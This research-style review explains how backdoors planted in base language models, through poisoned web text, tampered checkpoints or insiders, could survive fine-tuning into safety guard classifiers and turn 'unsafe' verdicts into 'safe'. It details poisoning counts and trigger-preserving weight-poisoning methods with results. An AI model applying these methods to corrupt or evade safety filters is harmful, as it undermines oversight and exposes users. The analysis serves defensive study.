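# Backdoors in a base model and the safety classifiers fine-tuned from it

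## What is a guard model, and how can it inherit a backdoor?

A guard model is a classifier that screens users' prompts and an AI system's draft answers, labeling each one safe or unsafe. The surrounding software then blocks anything labeled unsafe. The model that answers users, and whose inputs and outputs the guard checks, is called the protected model. For example, a bank might run every customer message through a guard before its chatbot receives it, and every reply before the customer sees it.

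Developers usually build a guard by training an existing language model a little further on labelled examples. They do this because a model trained on much of the web can tell a threat from a joke far better than one trained only on a few thousand examples. But if somebody hid a malicious behaviour in the existing model before the guard's developer downloaded it, the guard may carry that behaviour too, and so may the chatbot behind the guard.

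### Base models, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A base model is one that a developer trains on a large general corpus and that others train further to make more specialised models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is a network with about eight billion adjustable numbers, called weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Meta publishes two for this model, one from the end of the general training (pretraining) and one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from after further training to follow instructions. Fine-tuning means continuing to train from a checkpoint on a smaller and narrower dataset, as when a hospital trains a general model on its own discharge letters. Post-training refers to everything done to a model after pretraining.

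### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular word, phrase or other feature, called the trigger. The payload is what the model does in response. For example, a backdoored classifier might sort film reviews correctly, except that it labels any review containing "cf" as positive. Here "cf" is the trigger and the positive label is the payload.

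Triggers can take many forms besides odd strings. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists exclamation marks in place of full stops, an unusual sentence structure, a whole prompt in mock-Elizabethan English, and triggers spread over several turns of a conversation. The subtler kinds are harder to notice in a training set because each poisoned example reads like ordinary text.

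A formal definition from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) covers all of these. Let V be a function that returns 1 if an input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. A backdoored model behaves like a benign model wherever V(x) = 0 and emits an output of the attacker's choosing, r*, wherever V(x) = 1. For a guard model G, the r* that matters most is the label "safe":

- G(x) = the label a benign guard would give, if V(x) = 0
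- G(x) = "safe", if V(x) = 1

An attacker could also choose "unsafe" as the payload, making the guard block harmless text. This would be a nuisance, but it would not let harmful text through.

Attackers can install such a behaviour by data poisoning (placing harmful examples in the training data) or by weight poisoning (altering a checkpoint directly before others build on it). *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes data poisoning for a text classifier. The attacker takes some clean examples, applies a function f that inserts the trigger, replaces each true label with a target class, and mixes the results back into the dataset. The poisoning rate γ is the poisoned share of the final dataset. The paper then assumes that the attacker publishes the model on a public platform, and that whoever downloads it has no information about the trigger or the target class and no trusted clean copy for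 comparison. A guard developer who starts from a downloaded checkpoint is in much the same position. The amount of poison an attacker needs differs between small classifiers and large language models.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 harmful prompts and the guard labels 930 of them safe, the rate is 93%. That figure means little alone, because a guard also misses some harmful prompts without the trigger. If it labels 150 of the same prompts safe when the trigger is absent, only the difference of 78 percentage points might be due to the backdoor. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) therefore reports two rates for the chatbots it studies, one for harmful prompts with the trigger and one for those without it.

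The untriggered rate matters especially for guards, because they often make errors even without a trigger. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares guards on seven English sets of model responses. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, and has a maximum of 100. Meta's Llama Guard 3 averaged 70.7. The largest Qwen3Guard averaged 83.9, using whichever of two settings scored better on each benchmark.

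### How a developer turns a base model into a guard

Most later guards follow the pattern of Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took the first human message from each conversation in a published Anthropic dataset about harmful topics. They then used an internal Llama checkpoint to generate responses, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, whose job is to attack the company's own models, labelled every prompt and response as safe or unsafe and assigned a category of harm. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, with three quarters used for training and the rest for evaluation.

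Each training example is a text with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's or the assistant's messages, a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the required answer format. The correct answer is the single word "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct word becomes the most probable continuation. In some examples, the developers deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the guard would learn to judge by the list it is given.

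The amount of this training varies widely. Inan and colleagues at Meta ran 500 steps, about one pass through their data. The Qwen team used more than 1.19 million samples, about 85 times as many as in Meta's whole dataset. A backdoor in the base model would have to survive much more training in Qwen's case.

**Full fine-tuning**, the simplest method, updates every weight in the model. Each weight starts from its value in the base model and may not move far from it. With common optimisers, one training step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Llama Guard's learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶, so 500 steps could change a weight by about 0.001, while weights in this kind of network are typically in the hundredths. Small changes can still alter behaviour a great deal, as the success of Llama Guard's fine-tuning shows, so this estimate does not establish whether a backdoor would persist.

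Each token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary has its own row of numbers in the input table, and training corrects a row only when its token appears in the data. A rare token that never appears in the guard's labelled examples therefore keeps the row it had in the base model, apart from any shrinkage the optimiser applies to all weights.

**LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the base model and trains small additional matrices beside it. If W is one of the frozen weight matrices, the guard computes with

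W′ = W + (α / r) · B A

where A has r rows, B has r columns, and the rank r is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16 the two added matrices hold 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many. The constant α sets how strongly the addition counts.

NVIDIA publishes the settings for one of its guards, Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, which uses adapters with a rank of 16 and an α of 32 on the attention matrices, feed-forward matrices and output layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The input embedding table and normalisation weights have no adapters, so they remain exactly as Meta released them. The matrices with adapters also keep their original values, but their effect changes because the adapter adds to them. Removing the adapter restores the base model, including any backdoor it contained.

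A guard that writes its verdict as text needs no new parts. Software compares the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first word with a threshold. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes the same arrangement with the words "Yes" and "No" and a threshold that each operator can set. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a guard that takes a question about the content and returns one continuous score. The two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) reason in writing about a policy that the operator supplies before they label the content. This puts more text between the trigger and the verdict, which creates more places where a backdoor could act or fail to act.

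Other guards have a classification head, a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state into a score for each label. Stream Qwen3Guard, one of the two variants in the Qwen report, has a head that classifies every token as the protected model generates it. The head's weights are new and cannot contain anything from the base model. But its input comes entirely from the layers below it, so a trigger that changes their state also changes what the head classifies. A developer may train those layers along with the head or leave them frozen.

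### Where current guards come from

The table lists eight guards or guard families and the model each developer started from. Its sources are the documents above, Google's paper *ShieldGemma* (2024), and the model card for NVIDIA's *Aegis AI Content Safety LlamaGuard Defensive 1.0*.

| Guard | Starting point | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (7B) | Llama 2 7B | Inan and colleagues |
| Aegis LlamaGuard Defensive 1.0 (7B) | Llama Guard, itself from Llama 2 7B | NVIDIA |
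| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | NVIDIA |
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B, 27B) | Gemma 2 | *ShieldGemma* |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20b, 120b) | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| Granite Guardian | IBM's Granite family | *Granite Guardian* |
| Shieldstral (3B) | Ministral-3B | *Shieldstral* |

Most of these developers built their guard on one of their own models, and they usually also offer a chatbot made from the same weights. An exception is WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, which is built on Mistral-7B-v0.3, according to the survey of guards in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). A guard also doesn't have to come from a chatbot-style model. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) adapted an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, a network that processes the whole text in one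 pass and generates no text. They report accuracy competitive with guards 23 to 90 times its size.

Aegis is two generations removed from Llama 2 7B. Meta fine-tuned that model into Llama Guard, which NVIDIA then fine-tuned into Aegis. Secondary papers disagree about Aegis's base, but NVIDIA's model card and *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) both name Llama Guard. The size fits too, since *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the Aegis guards at 7 billion parameters, the size of Llama 2 7B. NVIDIA trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 on 11,000 samples, and a user runs the guard by loading NVIDIA's adapter on top of Meta's original Llama Guard weights. A backdoor in Llama 2 7B would thus have to survive both Meta's training and NVIDIA's to affect Aegis, whereas one that an attacker had added to Llama Guard would have to survive only NVIDIA's.

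### How much the guard and the protected model share

A backdoor in a guard is most useful to an attacker if the same trigger also works on the model the guard protects. Whether one trigger can work on both depends on what the two models have in common.

An operator who runs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a chatbot, with Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 in front of it, is using two models that started from the same file. Anything in that file, whether it came from the training data or from an edit to the weights, was in both models at the start. The Qwen report describes a similar case. Its developers used the 4B Qwen3Guard to score Qwen3-4B's outputs during reinforcement learning, so the guard shaped a chatbot of the same family and size. They used other judges, including WildGuard, for the final safety evaluation in case the chatbot had only learned to satisfy its own guard.

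Whether a guard and a chatbot share a backdoor also depends on where the two models branch. *GuardReasoner-Omni* lists the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B as the base of Llama Guard 3, so the guard shares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pretraining but not its instruction training. A backdoor introduced during that instruction training would affect the chatbot but not the guard.

Some guards are hardly separate models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes a guard that classifies prompts using the protected model's internal states. It measures how far each layer's state points in a direction associated with harm, condenses the measurements into seven numbers, and feeds those to a network of 288 parameters. The protected model's weights do not change. If a trigger altered the protected model's internal states, the classifier would have only the altered states to work from.

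Two models of different sizes from one developer have different weights but may share much of their pretraining text. Editing one model's weights does not change the other. Poisoned documents in the shared text could reach both, but each model would have to learn the backdoor separately, and a large model might learn to respond to a trigger that a small one did not.

Two models can be more closely related than their weights suggest if one was distilled from the other, meaning trained to imitate it. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* reports that a clean student acquired a backdoor from a teacher with the same base model, even as the student became safer on prompts without the trigger. Between models of different sizes, substantial transfer seemed to need more poisoned training samples.

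A guard and the chatbot it protects may share neither a checkpoint nor a pretraining corpus. A guard made from Mistral-7B-v0.3, for example, shares no checkpoint with a Qwen chatbot it protects. It is harder to be sure that the two share no pretraining data, because developers rarely publish their data in full and many draw on the same public web pages. Ghosh and colleagues sought variety in pretraining data, architecture and size for their group of guards, and included a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model alongside Llama Guard. Even so, two of their three guards came from Llama Guard.

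A model can influence a guard through training labels even if the two share no weights. The Qwen team had several Qwen models vote on labels for Qwen3Guard's training data and later used Qwen3-32B to correct those labels. If those models carried a backdoor, they could pass false labels to the guard, but only for texts that happened to contain the trigger. For ExpGuard, a guard for finance, medicine and law, Choi and colleagues instead used labelling models from three different companies, so that all three would be less likely to make the same mistake.

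### What would count as inheritance

A guard model inherits a backdoor when the backdoor in its base model survives fine-tuning. The guard must still react to the trigger, and the reaction must still affect its verdict. An attacker who poisons a general-purpose model usually trains it to produce specific text, such as an insult or a compliant answer to a dangerous request. The guard's developer then trains the model to answer every input with "safe" or "unsafe". After this training, the trigger may still disturb the model's internal state but leave the verdict correct, or it may push the verdict in a direction the attacker never chose.

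Odd strings can confuse any classifier, so comparing a guard's results on triggered and untriggered inputs is not enough to show that it inherited a backdoor. A fair test also needs a second guard, built the same way from a clean copy of the base model and given the same triggered prompts. If the guard from the poisoned base lets through 60% of them and the guard from the clean base lets through 55%, the base model's backdoor explains very little of the 60%.

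*Malice in Agentland* (2025) runs a similar experiment on AI agents, which are models that operate tools and websites. It fine-tunes models that already contain a backdoor on only clean data, in one setting with about 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, to see whether more clean training removes the behaviour. Those agents do the same kind of work before and after the clean training, whereas a base model that becomes a guard takes on an entirely different task. The question for guards is whether a backdoor planted in the base model survives that change and can still turn an "unsafe" verdict into a "safe" one.

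## How could a backdoor get into a base model, and how much poison does it take?

An attacker can backdoor a base model by publishing poisoned text where the developer's crawler will collect it, distributing an altered checkpoint, or working inside the organisation that trains the model. Publishing text needs the least access, and researchers have studied it most.

### Public web text

Developers pretrain base models largely on text that automated programs called crawlers collect from the web. Anyone who can publish a web page, edit an online encyclopedia or leave a comment can therefore try to get text into the training data without access to the developer's systems.

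Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the damage that would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could get anything into the data at all, and found two ways to do it.

The first attack concerned image datasets published as lists of web addresses and captions, which left each user to download the images. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, and anyone who bought one could serve new images to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. They bought a few domains for each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and counted more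 than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The second way was to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before it was copied into one of the periodic snapshots that developers usually train on. This was possible because the snapshot schedule was predictable. The snapshot would keep the bad version even if a volunteer reversed the edit minutes later.

To test what such access could achieve, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-and-text model on the result. One aim was to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a chosen image as unsafe, which worked more than 90% of the time. Poisoning one model's training data thus changed what a safety filter flagged. However, the attack made the filter block too much, and it affected only chosen images, not any image with a trigger.

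Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison two of the datasets, but found none. Only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the datasets added checks that reveal whether a file has changed, so the weakness behind the 2023 prices has been partly fixed.

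Hostile text has since turned up in real training data. Some website owners who object to AI run software that feeds crawlers endless generated pages, or text and code with deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers build their corpora. One of the generated pages had also reached FineWeb, a filtered pretraining dataset. These documents show that hostile text can get past real filters, but they contain no trigger or payload, so they are not evidence of a real backdoor attack. The paper also reports that 93.6% of the code from one of the services passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of the service's code contained errors, which the pipeline was not designed to check for.

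### A tampered or substituted checkpoint

An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint needs an account on a model hub, such as Hugging Face, and a way to get a developer to choose the altered file. They might offer it as an improved or compressed version of a well-known model, or take over the account that publishes the original. They do not need to pay for pretraining, because they can change the weights of a finished model.

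*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) studied this kind of insertion in 18 checkpoints from 14 architecture families, ranging from 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. Nearly all the guards in the table above fall within that range.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that Hugging Face completed its security scan of several poisoned files without raising a warning. The researchers then removed the files. The backdoor was in the chat template, a short text that sets how software arranges a conversation before the model reads it. A guard developer who took only the weights and wrote a new prompt format would leave this backdoor behind. But the scans listed in the paper look for malware and unsafe code, and none of them tests how a model behaves, so a backdoor in the weights would presumably pass too.

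Both studies are demonstrations by researchers, not attacks on real users. A digital signature could reveal that a file had been substituted, but not that a backdoor was already in the file when the publisher signed it.

### An insider

An insider is an employee or contractor who can change the training data, the training code or the stored weights. They can add poison after the filters have run, and they don't have to persuade anyone to download anything. They may also be able to choose when the poison appears during training.

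Contractors who write fine-tuning examples have a narrower version of this access. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that adversaries could infiltrate these workforces, but does not report a case. It adds that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the public web.

In most laboratory experiments on pretraining, researchers mix the poison directly into the corpus. This resembles an insider's position more than an outsider's, because no intermediate step can remove the poison before the model trains on it.

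### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, ran what was then the largest such experiment. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text.

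The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They trained three models for each of the 24 resulting combinations, using different random starting conditions, for 72 models in all.

The payload was random gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it directly in a base model, without first training the model to answer questions. They compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

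With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet it needed no more poison. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage in each model. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, all four sizes began to produce gibberish between about a quarter of the way and just over halfway through training. A likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

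Souly and colleagues then tried a second payload, which makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training the public 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. At any given share, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

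They also tested how clean training affects this second backdoor. Once it worked almost every time, they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest. Pythia's original run still had about 71,000 steps to go at that halfway point, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would have lasted to the end of a full run.

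In a third set of experiments, more relevant to guard developers, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the checkpoint from which NVIDIA built its guard, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. This backdoor would be far more useful to an attacker than one that produces gibberish, but it entered through fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data.

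Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In its account of the joint work, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Why a count and a percentage give different pictures

Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with 0.1% of the corpora for Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, and with 0.1% of a hypothetical corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a realistic size for a current open model.

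| Corpus | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.0000028% | about 8.9 million |

Collecting more text protects a developer if an attack needs 0.1% of the corpus, since few attackers could place nine million documents. It gives no protection if the attack needs only 250 documents, and may even help the attacker, because a larger corpus draws on more websites where the poison could be put.

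The last row goes well beyond the evidence. Souly and colleagues trained their models on at most 40 tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets almost 1,900 per parameter, and many guards start from small models trained this heavily. The much larger amount of clean text could weaken a backdoor, as clean text did in the German-switching experiment, or poison might keep appearing often enough during training to maintain it.

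A percentage is still the right measure for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. If ε is the corrupted share and Δ the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly fitted

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. The damage therefore shrinks towards zero as the share does. A backdoor behaves differently, because the model meets the trigger almost nowhere except in the poisoned documents, and clean text gives it little reason to unlearn the association. This is also why a tiny share of poison can plant a backdoor without lowering the model's scores on ordinary tests.

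The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the payload. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them into agents with clean data. With 0.1% poison, about half a million documents, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5% of prompts.

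Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with far fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. The command was harder to learn than gibberish, and the later agent training may have weakened the backdoor, so the comparison doesn't show why the rate was so low. But it suggests that 250 documents should not be used as an estimate for every backdoor. None of these experiments used pretraining data to plant a false "safe" verdict, so the number of documents needed to do this in a guard is unknown.

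### Does poison get through crawling and filtering?

An outsider's text has to be collected by the crawler and pass the developer's filters before it can affect a model. Anthropic considers this a greater obstacle for attackers than the number of poisoned documents needed.

An attacker could poison pretraining data by editing Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia's tokens. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open pretraining corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined a route open on far more sites, the comment sections of ordinary web pages.

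They estimated the chance that an attempted comment would end up in a corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

- 3.4% of pages had a comment section, in a sample of 181,857 from Common Crawl.
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the plain text from the page.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters used for Dolma 3, which check such things as length, repetition, language and quality.

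An attacker who tried to comment on random web pages would get a poisoned document into the corpus on about 0.13% of them, so 250 poisoned documents would take about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Most of those pages would have no comment section. On pages that do have one, about 4% of comments got through, so 250 successes would take roughly 6,300 comments.

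Graf and colleagues simulated all of this. They inserted comments into stored copies of pages, and tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves. On live sites, moderators and spam filters would remove some comments. Developers' private filters might also keep more or fewer of the comments than Dolma 3's filters did.

There are other reasons to be cautious about combining these figures with the 250-document result. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poison. The type of poison also affects how much of it reaches the model, because some developers have a language model rewrite their web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed poison designed to make a model produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the false claims in another kind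 of poison survived. The 250-document result used the gibberish kind, which such a developer would probably remove.

Advertisements also place an outsider's words on many pages, but they did not work as a way to get poison into training data. A browser usually loads them separately from the page, and their text did not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments could change a model by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.001% of tokens poisoned, the largest base model favoured the attacker's choice in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. This general bias needs no trigger, and most of it disappeared after instruction training.

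### Triggers that never appear in the corpus

In the attacks described so far, a developer who knew the trigger could search the corpus for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted an association between a secret prompt and a secret response without including either in the training data. They wanted dataset owners to be able to detect unauthorized use of their data by testing models with the secret prompt. But an attacker could use the same method to plant a backdoor.

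The method works because training on any text shifts a model's weights slightly in some direction. Bouaziz and colleagues worked out which way the secret prompt and response would shift them, then used optimisation to find other texts that shifted them in nearly the same direction. A model that trains on enough of these texts indirectly learns to associate the secret prompt with the response.

They tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with fewer than 0.005% of training tokens poisoned. They checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's most likely predictions, a weaker requirement than producing the whole response. The largest model matched the response so well that a model not trained on the poison would have had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of matching it as well.

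The method requires the attacker to know how the target model divides text into tokens and to train a similar model first. The resulting texts were disjointed strings of words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated them all as low quality. A developer who filtered for quality would probably have removed them, even without suspecting an attack. Bouaziz and colleagues left open whether the association would survive post-training.

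## How can a backdoor planted before fine-tuning control a classifier made afterwards?

The most direct evidence on classifiers comes from experiments between 2020 and 2022. Several groups of researchers altered the weights of a small language model, fine-tuned it on clean data to make a classifier, and checked whether a trigger still changed the label.

Most of them used BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its base version has 110 million parameters, about one seventieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. BERT is an encoder and doesn't generate text. It computes an internal vector, a list of 768 numbers, for a special marker at the start of each text, and this vector serves as a summary of the text. The developer adds a classification head that takes this vector as input, and fine-tuning usually updates the rest of the model as well.

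An attacker who publishes a poisoned BERT cannot control how others fine-tune it. Some attacks are designed for a particular task, such as toxicity detection, while others are meant to work on any task.

### When the attacker can guess the task

In the simplest attack, the attacker trains BERT on examples that pair a trigger word with a chosen label, then publishes the model. Fine-tuning on the developer's data may undo this by moving the weights in other directions. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) looked for weights that would stay poisoned after fine-tuning.

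Let L_P measure how badly the model does at giving triggered texts the attacker's label, and let L_FT measure how badly it does at the developer's task. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η changes L_P by approximately

−η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, L_P goes up, and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned model to minimise

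L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term penalises weights at which the developer's first fine-tuning steps would damage the backdoor, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To calculate L_FT, the attacker needs either the developer's dataset, if it is public, or another dataset for a similar task.

They also changed the triggers' rows in the input table before the poisoned training began. They found ten words that strongly indicate the attacker's chosen label, such as "great" and "amazing" for a positive film review, and replaced the row of each trigger, such as "cf" or "mn", with the average of those words' rows. Fine-tuning barely changes the triggers' rows because the triggers are rare.

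The experiments covered film reviews, offensive posts and spam. For the last two, the attacker's chosen labels were "not toxic" and "not spam", which would let a text past a filter. The researchers inserted one trigger word into each review sentence, three into each post and thirty into each email, because the texts differed in length. The table shows the percentage of triggered texts that the finished classifier moved to the attacker's label. The "clean base" column is for a classifier made from ordinary BERT, "simple poisoning" leaves out both protections just described, and "full method" uses both.

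| Task | Attacker's data | Clean base | Simple poisoning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Developer's dataset | 4.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment | Other film reviews | 4.2 | 14.5 | 100 |
| Toxicity | Developer's dataset | 7.3 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Toxicity | Jigsaw comments | 7.3 | 74.2 | 96.7 |
| Toxicity | Twitter posts | 7.3 | 79.5 | 100 |
| Spam | Developer's dataset | 0.4 | 97.1 | 57.8 |
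| Spam | Other emails | 0.4 | 97.3 | 60.5 |

The toxicity results matter most here because a toxicity detector is itself a safeguard. With the full method, adding the trigger words got at least 96.7% of toxic posts past the detector, even when the attacker had only a different dataset from the one used for fine-tuning. The same words got 7.3% past a detector made from clean BERT, so the poisoned base accounts for nearly all of the effect. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor, because on posts without the trigger, the F1 score averaged over the two classes was between 79.3 and 80.9 for the poisoned detectors and 80.2 for the clean one.

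The attack worked less well on spam. Simple poisoning ruined the classifier, lowering its average F1 score on ordinary email from 99.0 to 41.0, so its apparent success in the table is misleading. The full method kept that score at 98.8 when the attacker had the developer's dataset, but the trigger then changed the label of only 57.8% of the spam. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam contains such strong clues, like repeated get-rich-quick offers, that a trigger can't easily outweigh them. For the same reason, a trigger might be less effective at getting a blatantly harmful request past a guard model.

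The developer's fine-tuning settings also affected how often the attack worked. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and using smaller batches cut the full method's success rate on sentiment to between 50% and 63%. On toxicity it remained between 81.7% and 100%, although with these settings the same triggers also fooled a classifier fine-tuned from a clean base 13.9% of the time.

Triggers can be real names as well as nonsense words, so an attacker could choose one that looks natural in a sentence. In another sentiment experiment, the researchers used the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, and the classifier labeled every negative review containing a trigger as positive.

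An attacker could guess a guard model's task fairly easily, because guards sort text into safe and unsafe, several developers publish their lists of harm categories, and collections of harmful prompts are publicly available. Like Kurita and colleagues' attacker with the Jigsaw or Twitter data, this attacker would have examples similar to the developer's but not the developer's own.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attack on image encoders in which the backdoor stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the published model. A developer who tested the base model before fine-tuning it might therefore find nothing. The attacker has to anticipate the type of task and the meaning of the target class, and collect a small matching dataset.

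### When the attacker does not know the task

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that doesn't require guessing the developer's task. The attacker ties the trigger to a value of the summary vector chosen in advance, rather than to a label. Any classifier a developer later builds on that vector will receive the same input whenever the trigger is present.

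They began with two copies of BERT and froze one. On ordinary text, they trained the other copy to match the frozen one's internal vectors, so that it would remain a useful base model. On text containing a trigger, they trained it to match every vector except the summary vector, which they pushed towards the value they had chosen. This required only 20,000 passages for each trigger and 100,000 clean passages, all unlabelled.

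A small example shows why this can control a classifier. Suppose that the summary vector has three numbers instead of 768, and that a guard calculates the score

s = w · h + b

where h is the summary vector and w and b are values that the guard learned during fine-tuning. The guard labels a text "safe" if s is above zero and "unsafe" otherwise. The attacker has arranged for every triggered text to produce the vector v = (1, 1, 1). Two developers independently fine-tune the poisoned base model:

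- Guard A learns w = (0.9, −0.4, 0.2) and b = −0.1.
- Guard B learns w = (0.3, −0.8, 0.1) and b = 0.1.

| Text | Summary vector | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a soup recipe | (0.7, −0.6, 0.2) | 0.81, safe | 0.81, safe |
| Threat against a neighbour | (−0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | −1.00, unsafe | −0.53, unsafe |
| Any text with the trigger | (1, 1, 1) | 0.60, safe | −0.30, unsafe |

With the trigger added, the recipe request and the threat both become (1, 1, 1), so each guard gives them the same label regardless of their content. But that label differs between the two guards, although both classify ordinary text correctly. Each guard learned from the developers' data where ordinary texts lie, and v is not an ordinary text. Its label depends on w and b, which vary with the training data, the random starting values of the head and the course of fine-tuning. None of these exist when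 the attacker publishes the base model.

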